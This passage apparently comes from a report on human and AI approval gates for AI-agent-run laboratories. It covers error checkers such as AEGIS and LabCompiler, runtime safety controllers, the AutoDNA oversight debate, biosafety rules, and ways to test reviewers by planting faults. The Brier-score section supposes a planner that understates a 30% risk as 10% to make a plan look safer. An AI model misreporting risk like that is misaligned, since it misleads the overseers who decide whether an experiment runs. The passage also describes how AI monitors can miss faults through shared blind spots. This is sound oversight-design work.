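A correction can also change the experiment. In one example, the code sets a centrifuge to 25,000 g (25,000 times the force of gravity), but the rotor's limit is 15,000 g, so BioProAgent lowers the setting to that limit. This protects the rotor, but the particles may no longer settle in the planned time. If a scientist had approved the plan at 25,000 g, the corrected version would be a different experiment and should go back for approval.

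*AEGIS* checks for mistakes that depend on the type of assay. A language model checks the robot's code against 22 written rules, covering steps such as changing tips and mixing after each dilution. The test set had 13 plans with one planted bug each and 11 plans that were supposed to be correct. All five language models tested caught all 13 bugs. They also found a real error in two of the supposedly correct plans, which were tutorials from the robot's manufacturer.

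Each model raised one to three false alarms on the nine correct plans when given the written rules, and three to eight without them. The rules mattered more than the choice of model, and a free model did as well as the best commercial ones. Simple pattern-matching with no language model missed five bugs.

AEGIS caught all 13 planted bugs, but each bug broke one of its 22 rules, so the test doesn't show whether AEGIS can find errors that the rules don't cover. The sample is also small. A checker that missed 20% of such bugs would still catch all 13 about 5% of the time. And since a language model applies the rules, it can misjudge a plan even when the relevant rule is correct.

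False alarms become a bigger problem when few plans are flawed. Suppose 20 of 1,000 plans are flawed, and a checker catches all of them but also flags one in nine correct plans. About 109 of its 129 alarms, or 84%, would be false. Reviewers who get used to dismissing alarms might dismiss some of the 20 real ones.

*LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repairs a faulty protocol before turning it into instructions. The system tries up to 12 times, records each change it accepts, and leaves an ambiguity for a person if the evidence doesn't resolve it. It then assigns each group of steps to one of 45 devices or, if none is suitable, to a person.

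The researchers tested the repairs on 2,000 protocols with planted errors and 259 with real mistakes, written by teams in iGEM, a synthetic-biology competition. The best version identified the type of error in about 77% of cases in both sets. Its repairs scored 54.0 out of 100 on the planted errors and 55.5 on the real ones, where a partly correct repair earns 50. These scores were higher than those of the leading language models working alone, but they mean that many repairs were incomplete or wrong.

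LabCompiler detected 93.8% of missing-step errors, but its repairs for them scored only 44.4. A warning that a step seems to be missing may therefore be more trustworthy than the step the software suggests. Human reviewers, who are often poor at noticing omissions, could use the warning and supply the step themselves.

Li and colleagues tested the later stages separately. LabCompiler correctly assigned 74.7% of the groups of steps to a device or a person. For the groups meant for automation, its code passed the device's checks 63.3% of the time. Two language models graded how closely the code matched the intended experiment, and the average score was 53.8 out of 100. Li and colleagues did not run the experiments in a laboratory.

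### Intervening during a run

Checks before a run can't respond to a reaction that heats up faster than expected. *Safe-SDL* proposes a controller that adjusts unsafe commands while a process is under way. It relies on a control barrier function, h, which is positive when the laboratory is in a safe state, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The controller applies the command closest to the AI system's request that satisfies

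dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. As h approaches zero, the speed at which it may fall also approaches zero, so the process can approach the boundary but not cross it.

For a reaction that must stay below 80 °C, h could be 80 − T, where T is the temperature. The rule then limits the heating rate to γ(80 − T). If γ is 0.1 per minute, the mixture can warm at most 2 °C per minute at 60 °C and at most 0.1 °C per minute at 79 °C. If an agent commands 5 °C per minute at 60 °C, the controller reduces the rate to 2 °C per minute.

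The proof assumes that the controller measures the temperature accurately and has a correct model of how it changes. If the thermometer reads 5 degrees low, the mixture could get as hot as 85 °C. The controller must also have a command that keeps the process safe. No such command exists if a reaction produces heat faster than the cooling system can remove it.

*Safe-SDL* also treats each laboratory operation as a transaction, a method that databases use to avoid half-finished changes. The software locks the equipment, simulates the operation, tests it against the limits, carries it out and confirms the result. If anything fails, it aborts and rolls back the change. But it can't separate two liquids after a robot has mixed them, so the most useful checks are the ones before the physical step.

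The runtime part of AEGIS uses a camera to look for failures that the OT-2 can't detect. A program learns what normal pipetting looks like and flags wells that look different. On recorded images, it caught 23 of 36 planted failures but also flagged six of ten normal wells.

In live use, the program therefore can't stop the robot by itself. It sends images of suspicious wells to a language model that can interpret them, and the robot pauses only if that model also detects a failure. An operator can instead have the model check every well after the first six, which the system uses for calibration and assumes are normal. The developers ran each live test five times.

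| Planted failure | Liquid | Caught when the model checked suspicious wells | Caught when the model checked every later well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only part of the liquid dispensed | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Only part of the liquid dispensed | Yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Only part of the liquid dispensed | Water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| No liquid drawn up | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Missing tip | Red dye | 5 of 5 | Not tested |

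The extra checks helped with the dyes but not much with water, which is almost invisible in a clear tip. They would also raise the estimated cost for a 96-well plate from $1.63 to $10.33. The live tests produced only one false pause, on a normal well of water, but included too few runs to estimate how often false pauses would happen.

Even when AEGIS caught a failure, the robot took about 13 seconds to stop. If a protocol uses the same tip for several wells, the robot may contaminate the next well before it pauses. The Toronto system also has a delay. Liu and colleagues explain that a researcher can revoke the agent's permission to run things at any time, but the change takes effect only at the agent's next action.

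### What a valid plan can still get wrong

One planted error in Li and colleagues' test changes an incubation temperature from 37 °C to 4 °C. An incubator may be able to reach both temperatures, so the faulty plan can pass every equipment check, even though most reactions that need body temperature would barely proceed at 4 °C. An assay rule could catch the error, but only if someone had already written that rule.

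A rule for each step can also miss a danger that builds up over many steps. Suppose a laboratory responded to the Texas Tech explosion by programming a robot never to make more than 100 milligrams of the compound in one batch. The robot could still make 100 batches and collect them in one container, for a total of 10 grams, about the amount the students made. Preventing this would take a second rule limiting the total amount in storage, and software with an accurate record of what is in every container, including those that people have filled or emptied by hand.

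It is harder still to write a rule that detects when an experiment answers the wrong question. Suppose a scientist wants to know whether a compound kills cancer cells, and the agent plans an assay that measures only whether the cells stop multiplying. The robot may run the assay safely, accurately and within budget, but cells that have stopped multiplying may still be alive. Software that checks only the robot's code can't find this mistake, because the code doesn't contain the scientist's question. The reviewer can find it by comparing the planned measurement with the question.

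Someone also has to maintain the rules. Adding a new type of assay to AEGIS requires editing just one file, so the system is easy to extend, but a mistake in that file affects every later check. Strickland and colleagues note that organisations need to decide who may add, review and retire the tools in a registry. Organisations also need to decide who may change the limits. The Toronto researcher raised the injection limit outside the approval step, and the software then enforced the new limit as strictly as the old one.

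## Does it matter who approves?

The scientist who asked for an experiment knows its purpose and usually wants it to run. A colleague, a committee or a second AI system may care less about the result, but is likely to miss things the scientist would notice. The choice of approver became a subject of public debate in November 2026, when researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a paper in *Nature* about AutoDNA, a laboratory where AI agents plan and run molecular biology experiments.

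### AutoDNA

An AutoDNA user types a request in ordinary language. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026) describes how the system divides the work among agents that search the literature, choose reagents, design the procedure, write code, run the hardware and analyse the results. A central agent coordinates them and decides what to do next. The system uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and can control more than 20 kinds of equipment, according to *Tác nhân AI tự vận hành phòng thí nghiệm sinh học* (VnExpress, 2026).

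In the longest demonstration, the researchers asked AutoDNA to store a sentence in DNA and read it back. It made and sequenced 78 strands and recovered the sentence exactly. 新浪网's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026) reports that this took about 203.5 hours and 11,382 hardware operations, or roughly one every 64 seconds. A person could easily have approved the plan once at the start but could not have approved each operation separately.

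People still did a good deal of work. They cleared waste, replaced buffer solutions and tubes, and added pipette tips (108 during the run, according to VnExpress). *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) adds that people built and configured the laboratory, prepared reagents, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some results. None of these jobs involves deciding whether an experiment should go ahead.

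In another demonstration, AutoDNA searched for a better way to build DNA with enzymes. It tried different buffers, detergent-like additives, reaction times and concentrations, and nobody had to define the full range of options first. It reached an average yield of 97.8% per step, about as good as published results from human experts. The freedom to search widely probably helped, but it makes advance approval harder, because a reviewer cannot work out the worst that a search with no stated bounds might do, the way the Toronto researcher could for 20 injections.

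In *Nature*'s news report, which Turner quotes, the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks objected to the lack of oversight: "You set up this operation, and then you're not in the loop." Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with explicit steps for human authorisation and a way to monitor and pause experiments.

Chen's reply implies that the published system lacked at least some of these safeguards, which concedes much of the objection. The demonstrations used only DNA and RNA, not living cells or animals, so the omission probably put nobody in danger. But the reply, at least as Turner quotes it, does not specify who would give the authorisation.

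### The scientist who asked

The requester is the best judge of whether a plan answers the right question. For example, the researcher in the ion-beam experiment could confirm which sample was in which position, which an outside reviewer could not have done from the written plan.

The requester also has the strongest interest in approving the plan. The Texas Tech students who misjudged the danger of their explosive compound had a practical reason to prefer a larger batch, though they meant no harm.

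AutoDNA's developers hope that systems like it will let non-specialists order complete experiments. Such a user may know exactly what result they want but be unable to tell whether the procedure is sound. In the AutoLabs study, non-experts' answers to the agent's questions made some plans worse. As Turner points out, an automated laboratory still depends on human expertise, but the person making the request may not supply it. If that person is also the only approver, nobody with the relevant knowledge has to look at the plan.

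### Accidents and misuse

AutoDNA runs its generated code in a simulation before sending anything to the instruments. The simulation tracks liquid volumes and checks instrument settings and equipment positions. In one experiment, it caught code that would have measured a sample's fluorescence before the sample was in the instrument.

Checks like this guard against accidents. In a commentary published with the paper, James Zou of Stanford University distinguishes this kind of operational safety from biosecurity, which aims to prevent deliberate misuse of biology. Zou recommends screening proposed experiments before anyone runs them.

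An approval gate that works perfectly against accidents can still fail completely to prevent misuse. Suppose a requester wants a harmful result. The agent writes an accurate plan with well-calibrated estimates of time, cost and the chance of success. The requester reads it carefully and approves it, and the software enforces every limit. All three of the gate's guarantees to the requester hold: nothing ran without permission, the approver was well informed, and the experiment turned out as the approver wanted. Better error checking would only make the harmful plan more likely to work, and the people who might be hurt had no part in the decision.

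Preventing misuse therefore requires someone other than the requester to ask who wants the result and why. Turner calls for screening, access controls and records of who authorised the work. Turner also wants developers to test whether the complete system detects prohibited experiments, which testing the language model's written answers would not show. The AutoDNA paper does not establish that a novice could use the system for dangerous work, or how much the system would help.

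Accidents, as well as misuse, are a reason to want an independent reviewer. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that assessments of AI in biology have concentrated on deliberate misuse and should give more attention to accidents, which are frequent but usually less serious. It predicts that AI will increase the volume and speed of biological work, which may create more opportunities for both accidents and misuse.

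### An expert colleague

A colleague who knows the technique can catch errors that the requester is too close to the project to notice or lacks the training to recognise. They may also be less prone to the planning fallacy when judging someone else's project. The engineer in the AutoLabs study improved most of the plans.

The person who approves a plan has to be an expert in the part of it that is likely to fail. A synthetic chemist may spot a dangerous combination of reagents but know nothing about the robot's pipettes. A laboratory that sends every plan to its most senior scientist may get less useful reviews than one that sends some plans to the technician who repairs the equipment.

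Colleagues are not fully independent either. They may want the requester to approve their own plans later, and a student may find it hard to refuse a professor. Reviewing a plan properly also takes time, and the colleague may get no credit for it. Requiring a second person's approval does give some protection against misuse, because someone acting alone must deceive or recruit a colleague. But the colleague may know only what the requester has told them about the plan's purpose.

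### Biosafety committees

An institutional biosafety committee has to review much US biology research before it starts. The current rules are the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Guidelines, which cover work with recombinant and synthetic DNA and RNA at institutions that NIH supports. Some experiments need approval, and others need only notification.

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), released on August 19, sets out a draft policy that would replace the Guidelines and also cover disease-causing microbes, toxins and other biohazards. Public comments closed on October 19. NIH (2026) planned to publish the final policy in the fall, and under the draft it would take effect six months later. If NIH keeps that delay, the current Guidelines will apply until at least April 2027.

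To address an approver's interest in saying yes, the draft would bar committee members from reviewing a project that they work on or have a financial stake in, except to provide information. The committee would need at least five members, at least two of them from outside the institution. The institution still benefits from research grants, but it could lose NIH funding if it broke the rules. It would have to report any research carried out without the required approval to NIH as a violation.

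A committee can assess whether the building, the procedures and people's training suit the hazard. It is poorly placed to check a robot's instructions because it approves whole projects, for up to three years at a time under the draft. The draft would also require approval for any change that might affect the original safety assessment before work continued. That rule suits a scientist who revises a protocol twice a year, but an agent may revise one after every result, including at night. The agent also cannot follow the committee's conditions unless someone has put them in its instructions, and the laboratory would have to turn them into enforced limits to make sure it follows them.

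According to NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026), the current Guidelines do not let one member, or a few, approve research on the committee's behalf. The draft policy would allow this for certain lower-risk work, such as experiments with well-characterised cell lines, so some reviews could become quicker.

Whether an experiment needs a committee's review depends on the biological material, so a highly autonomous experiment may not need one. AutoDNA's storage experiment would probably fall outside the draft policy even at a US university, because the draft covers genetically modified cells, viruses and organisms, but not harmless DNA in a tube. By contrast, the draft's definition of a "novel" agent or organism includes those created by synthetic biology together with AI. If official guidance gave no containment level for such an agent, the committee could not approve the research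 until NIH had authorised it.

Another US policy applies to dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful. According to FASEB's *Washington Update*, institutions and lead scientists must attest that their proposed research does not fall into this category. Those attestations come from the people who want to do the work, but the policy also creates an independent federal review board.

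### Chemicals, cloud laboratories and the EU AI Act

The US laboratory safety standard for hazardous chemicals leaves each employer to decide which operations need prior approval. An employer could require approval for every AI-written synthesis, but the standard does not require employers to do so.

A cloud laboratory's customer may be a stranger on another continent, so it matters more whether the provider checks who is asking. No US rule appears to require cloud laboratories in general to screen their customers. Providers often learn something about them anyway. The forum post *no there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* cites Tessa Alexanian's view that getting started is more like establishing a client relationship than opening an account and placing an order. But this contact exists for commercial reasons and could shrink as ordering becomes easier.

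The closest rules concern companies that make DNA to order, which can screen both the customer and the requested sequence. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces how US policy has moved from voluntary industry practice towards executive action and legislation, with similar efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. But NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that the latest US policy covers federally funded science, and argues that Congress should extend screening to everyone else. Screening also has to happen wherever the DNA is made. AutoDNA synthesised its own DNA, so a check of only orders from outside suppliers would have missed it.

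The EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. This is close to what Lucks asked for, but the Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Its list of high-risk uses also doesn't include running laboratory experiments. A research system like AutoDNA would therefore probably be exempt.

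AutoDNA identified a cancer-related mutation in a patient's sample. If a company sold such a system for diagnosis, the high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act could apply through EU law on medical devices. Those rules were originally due to start in August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the system, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

### Another AI system

An AI approver can read every plan in full at any hour without getting tired. SCP already allows an AI system to choose among ranked plans. Anthropic's automatic reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did, which suggests that software may be better than people at recognizing some known dangers.

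In *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols*, one model translates a written procedure into robot commands, and a different model checks the commands against the original for missing steps, wrong settings and incorrect order. If the second model finds an error, it sends the details back and the first model tries again. The developers chose two different models because a model may be biased when it checks its own work.

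This checker verifies the translation but does not check the procedure itself. A faithful translation will pass even if the original procedure uses the wrong temperature or is one that someone wrote to cause harm.

A second model is most useful as an approver when it makes different mistakes from the planner. Suppose the planner produces 100 flawed plans and the second model misses 20% of them, whatever the cause of the flaw. Then 20 get through. Now suppose 60 of the flaws come from a false belief that both models hold, perhaps because they learned from the same texts. The second model misses all 60, plus 20% of the other 40, so 68 get through. It could still catch 80% of the errors that researchers plant in a test, because those errors need not come from the shared belief.

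There is little direct evidence about how often this happens with laboratory plans. GPT-4o's high grades for GPT-5.2's plans in the LABSHIELD test are consistent with shared blind spots, but GPT-4o may simply have graded leniently. The GPT-5 protein project did not establish whether its automated reviewer helped.

An AI approver has no promotion or publication at stake, but the people who configure it may. A company that sells instrument time also has a reason to prefer an approver that rarely refuses. A requester can describe a harmful project as routine, and an AI approver that reads only the plan and that description cannot independently check who the requester is or what they intend.

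A laboratory can limit the damage from these weaknesses by letting the AI system reject plans but leaving approval to a person. The reviewer can then catch flaws that the AI system misses. The arrangement can backfire if the reviewer sees that the AI system has passed a plan and stops reading carefully.

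## How can a laboratory test and improve its approval gate?

A laboratory can test its approval gate by planting known faults in some plans and counting how many the reviewers miss. A log of approvals and rejections cannot show how good the gate is, because nobody knows how many of the approved plans were flawed. The laboratory can also compare the estimates on its plan cards with what happened. Together, these figures give a rough idea of how useful the gate is.

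### Planting faults

To test the gate, someone who knows the work introduces one fault into a sound plan and puts the plan in the reviewer's queue. Software must stop the faulty plan from running even if the reviewer approves it. The laboratory should also count how often the reviewer rejects sound plans, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every fault.

A test's result depends on the types of fault it includes. In the protocol test that Li and colleagues ran, Claude Opus 5 working alone identified the error type in 79% of cases where a setting or reagent was wrong, but in only 47% of cases where an instruction had become too vague to follow. A test made up entirely of wrong temperatures would therefore overstate the reviewer's ability. The test should also include plenty of missing steps. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology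 papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions.

A planted fault should also be consistent with the rest of the plan. Castro, Schuchert and colleagues (2026) planted four defects in the instructions an AI agent used to build a computer model (*LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices*). The agent resolved two without help, both of which contradicted something else in the instructions, and a third after a hint. It never found the fourth, which was consistent with the rest of the instructions. A later fitting step hid that defect's effect, so the finished model still matched the experimental data.

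Reviewers tend to miss more faults when faults are rare, so a test in which half the plans are flawed probably overstates the catch rate. Trust also takes time to build. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists first saw ten mammograms with correct suggestions from a supposed AI system, then 40 more, 12 of which had wrong suggestions. Even very experienced radiologists rated only 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right.

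Realistic tests are slow, however. If 2% of plans contain a planted fault, a laboratory needs 1,500 plans to test 30 faults, which would take almost six years at five plans a week. Small laboratories may have to plant faults more often and treat the result as optimistic.

Thirty faults is also a small sample. If a reviewer catches all 30, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10% at 95% confidence, by the same 3/p rule that applies to accident-free runs. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 faults without a miss.

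The test should record what reviewers decide as well as what they notice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents saw wrong risk estimates for breast images. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. A reviewer might similarly recognise a risky step but still approve the plan because the risk on its card is "low".

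A gate can have a high catch rate and still add nothing if later checks would have stopped the same faults. *RoboFACTS* (Lorite-Mora, 2026) tested this with an automatic gate in 80 attempts at simulated drone experiments, 60 of which had one of six faults. The gate could block a run in half the attempts and only recorded its verdict in the other half. It stopped three of the faults every time it could block, but later checks stopped the same three when it couldn't. Two other faults got past every check, so 10 of the 30 faulty attempts in each half produced a wrong result that counted as valid.

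Lorite-Mora then added two checks, which blocked all 15 new attempts with the three faults the gate had missed. Because Lorite-Mora already knew the faults, the result shows that a laboratory can turn a known failure into a check, but not that the gate would detect an unfamiliar one.

A laboratory can also learn from real errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments that a scientist ran with a team of AI agents at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The researchers kept every message and used a language model to trace who had introduced, caught and fixed each error. Between 59% and 68% of the corrections involved more than one participant. Records like these show which errors people are good at finding, but they can't show what share of all errors people catch, because they include only the errors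 that someone found.

### Checking the estimates

To check whether a planner's probabilities are calibrated, a laboratory can group past plans by the chance of failure shown on their cards and count the failures in each group. This table uses invented data for 200 plans.

| Stated chance of failure | Plans | Expected failures | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 5 | 12 |
| 20% | 60 | 12 | 15 |
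| 50% | 40 | 20 | 19 |

Chance could explain the differences between predicted and observed failure rates in the second and third rows. It is unlikely to explain the difference in the first, because 100 plans with a true failure rate of 5% would produce 12 or more failures less than once in 200 tries. This planner underestimates the risk of the plans it rates safest, which are also the ones a reviewer is most likely to skim.

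A scoring rule, such as the Brier score, reduces the whole record to one number. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each plan's stated chance of failure and its outcome, counted as 1 if the plan failed and 0 if it worked. Lower scores are better. A plan with a stated 20% chance of failure scores 0.04 if it works and 0.64 if it fails.

The Brier score, where lower is better, is called "proper" because a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its real estimate. If a planner estimates a 30% risk and reports 30%, its expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If it reports 10% to make the plan look safer, its expected score worsens to 0.25. A planner also scores better by separating weak plans from strong ones. Of the two calibrated planners described earlier, the one that gave every plan an 80% chance of success would score 0.16, and the one that gave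 some plans 90% and others 40% would score 0.12.

To check time and cost forecasts, the laboratory can divide each actual figure by the forecast it saved at approval. If the median ratio is 1.2, a typical plan takes or costs 20% more than forecast. The largest ratios are worth recording separately, because one run that takes five times as long as planned can disrupt other bookings. Even if the planner's estimates are unbiased, some of the average cost overrun will come from choosing plans for their low estimates, an effect called the optimizer's curse. If the cards give 90% ranges, about 90 of every 100 results should fall inside them.

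These checks cover only the plans that ran. A laboratory can learn more by running a random sample of plans that were rejected as wasteful and could not hurt anyone or damage anything. This would also show how often reviewers reject good plans.

### What a gate is worth

The average value of a gate per plan is

p·s·L − (1 − p)·f·R − c

Here p is the share of plans that are flawed, s is the catch rate, and L is the loss from running a flawed plan. The second term is the cost of rejecting good plans, where f is the share of good plans the reviewer rejects and R is the cost of each such rejection. The cost of reviewing one plan is c, which should include any time an instrument sits idle waiting for a decision.

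Suppose 5% of plans are flawed, the reviewer catches 60% of them, and each flawed run costs $50,000. The reviewer also rejects 10% of good plans at a cost of $2,000 each, and each review costs $100. On average, the gate prevents $1,500 in losses per plan, while wrong rejections cost $190 and the review costs $100, so the net saving is $1,210 per plan.

If the reviewer starts approving nearly everything, so that the catch rate falls to 10% and wrong rejections fall to 1%, the gate's value drops to $131. The gate still saves more than it costs, but it has lost almost 90% of its value, and the people waiting for approval might think it has improved because fewer of their plans are rejected.

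An imprecise test can be enough to decide whether to keep a gate. If a reviewer caught 6 of 10 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would be about 26% to 88%. Across that range, with the other figures from the first example, the gate would be worth about $365 to $1,900 per plan. The laboratory should keep it either way, so a larger test would not change the decision.

The catch rate in the formula should count only faults that nothing else would stop in time. In Lorite-Mora's experiment, blocking at the gate prevented no wrong results, so its value came only from ending bad attempts sooner. The formula is also a poor guide when a plan could cause a serious injury, such as the loss of a hand, because few laboratories would want to put a price on that. A fixed rule that such plans always need expert review removes the need to set one.

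### Which improvements have evidence behind them?

The best way to test an improvement is to give it to some reviewers and not others. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes one such study, in which machine-learning researchers had an hour to look for planted errors in an AI-written paper, with or without an AI auditor. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test with laboratory plans. The times in this table are rough estimates.

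| Improvement | Where researchers have tested or used it | Extra time per plan |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges instead of single figures | Tested on climate reports and computing costs | Seconds |
| Estimates based on past runs | Tested on computing costs and online experiments | Almost none once the records exist |
| Reviewer judges first | Tested on meal choices, X-rays and psychiatric decisions | A few minutes |
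| Highlighting risky steps | Similar designs tested on web browsing and writing | Seconds to minutes |
| Tiered review | Used in real laboratories, without a comparison group | Seconds for most plans |
| Dry runs | Used in real and simulated laboratories | Seconds to minutes |
| Small pilots | Used in real laboratories | Hours to days |

The earlier studies of climate wording and agents' computing costs suggest that giving ranges and using past records make estimates less misleading, but neither study measured whether people caught more bad plans. A laboratory can justify both changes as ways to improve budgets and schedules, without assuming that reviewers will be more careful.

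Asking reviewers to judge a plan before they see the estimates has the most experimental evidence, but that evidence is mixed. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people online to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals, some with help from a simulated AI system. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and others had to click to see it. Together, these designs reduced but did not eliminate reliance on wrong suggestions, compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

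Later results are less encouraging. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people read X-rays before seeing the AI system's opinion. When that opinion was wrong, their accuracy still fell by 4.8 percentage points, and students' accuracy fell by 9.6. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people made psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. None of the three designs meant to make people think harder reduced bias from AI recommendations.

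A laboratory could still ask reviewers for a first judgement on a sample of plans, to measure how the plan card affects their decisions. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording a clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision, then counting changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. If the laboratory planted faults in the sample, it could use the same kind of record to tell whether the card helps or misleads reviewers.

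There is only weak evidence for highlighting the steps that contribute most to the risk. In the closest study, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans for writing tasks, some with planted errors. The group that had to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed accepted flawed plans most often. The group that had to say what a step assumed accepted them least often.

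Ghosh and colleagues recommend the question about assumptions, but the only statistically significant difference was between the groups that got the two different questions. Neither group differed significantly from people who got no question. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the question about assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than no question. These results are not good evidence for adding either question to a plan card. Highlighting also can't mark a missing step, so a reviewer who reads only the highlighted steps may overlook more omissions.

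Tiered review reserves reviewers' time for the plans where a mistake costs most. Suppose that, of 1,000 plans, 100 could each lose $50,000 and the other 900 could each lose $500. With the figures from the first example, reviewing the 100 high-loss plans is worth $121,000 in total. Reviewing a low-loss plan loses about $90 on average, even if a wrong rejection costs only $50. Reviewing all 1,000 plans is therefore worth about $40,000, a third as much as reviewing only the high-loss plans.

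Software can check the cheap plans. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a program with fixed rules found all 553 faults that researchers had planted in the evidence for research claims, while two AI judges found 342 and 319. Such a program finds only the faults its rules cover, but it is fast. Lorite-Mora's gate took a median of 12.7 seconds and blocked none of the 20 faultless attempts. *AEGIS* took about 6 to 57 seconds per plan, depending on the language model.

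The Toronto campaign used tiered review in a real laboratory, with one human approval followed by software checks, but Liu and colleagues did not compare it with reviewing every injection. Tiered review also depends on sorting plans correctly, so people should review a random sample of the plans that the software classifies as routine.

A dry run tests the instructions without using up samples. The robot laboratory in *La Agente Óptima* has a mode in which the software allows only simulated experiments. Real chemistry can't start until a technician has finished setting up the robot. AEGIS notes that a simulator may still accept a scientifically wrong plan, because it checks only whether the robot can follow the instructions.

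A short real run can reveal problems that reading the settings would miss. In one of the Brookhaven experiments, an agent confirmed that the X-ray beam could move in steps as small as 0.01 mm. The scientist noticed on a plot that the measured points were still 0.05 mm apart, and another agent then corrected the code.

A laboratory can estimate when a pilot is worth its added cost. In the invented enzyme assay, adding a 12-well pilot to Plan B costs $108, takes three more hours, and raises the chance of a usable answer from 75% to 90%. Ignoring the delay, the pilot is worthwhile if a usable answer is worth more than $720 ($108 ÷ 0.15).

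### Do gates slow research too much?

AI systems can propose experiments much faster than people can review them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues that ideas are becoming easy to produce while testing them remains slow and expensive. If so, requiring human approval for every test could further delay a step that is already slow.

But if instruments are the bottleneck, there will usually be a queue of plans, which people can review before an instrument is free. A bad plan also wastes more when instrument time is scarce. Approval delays are more serious when an instrument sits idle until someone responds, as it might at night. Approving a whole campaign in advance avoids most of that delay.

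The little available evidence suggests that work can be fast even with frequent approvals. At Brookhaven, the median time to the first measurement of a requested change was 22 minutes from the scientist's request and 12 minutes from the scientist's authorisation. The time before authorisation included the agents' preparation of the change as well as the scientist's review. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that stops for an engineer's approval after every stage of a machine-learning experiment, yet completed several times as many experiments per engineer-week as people working by hand. These experiments ran on computers, where a short trial run uses few resources.

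A stronger version of the objection is that gates lose their value as planners improve, and the formula supports this. If the share of flawed plans in the first example falls from 5% to 1%, the gate's value falls from $1,210 to $2 per plan. In the GPT-5 protein project, two of 480 plates were badly flawed, so even a perfect reviewer costing $8 a plate would have paid off only if a wasted plate cost more than $1,920.

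Castro and colleagues dropped their gates once human reviewers had stopped finding errors. They then let agents build six models without human review, and the results were almost identical. This was reasonable for a computer model, which anyone can rebuild. But all six models came from the same instructions, so an error in them could have affected every model in the same way.

When a reviewer finds no faults in AI-generated plans, the plans may be sound or the reviewer may be missing faults. A laboratory can find out which by deliberately adding faults to some plans and checking whether the reviewer catches them. Before removing an approval gate, it should check that its reviewers can still catch the faults it is worried about.

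Whether anyone can undo the harm matters at least as much as how often plans are flawed. If 1% of plans are flawed and the reviewer catches 60% of them, the gate is worth $2 per plan when a mistake costs $50,000, and about $2,700 per plan when a mistake would destroy a $500,000 sample. Even if the reviewer caught only 10% because flaws are rare, the gate would still be worth about $200 per plan for the $500,000 sample.
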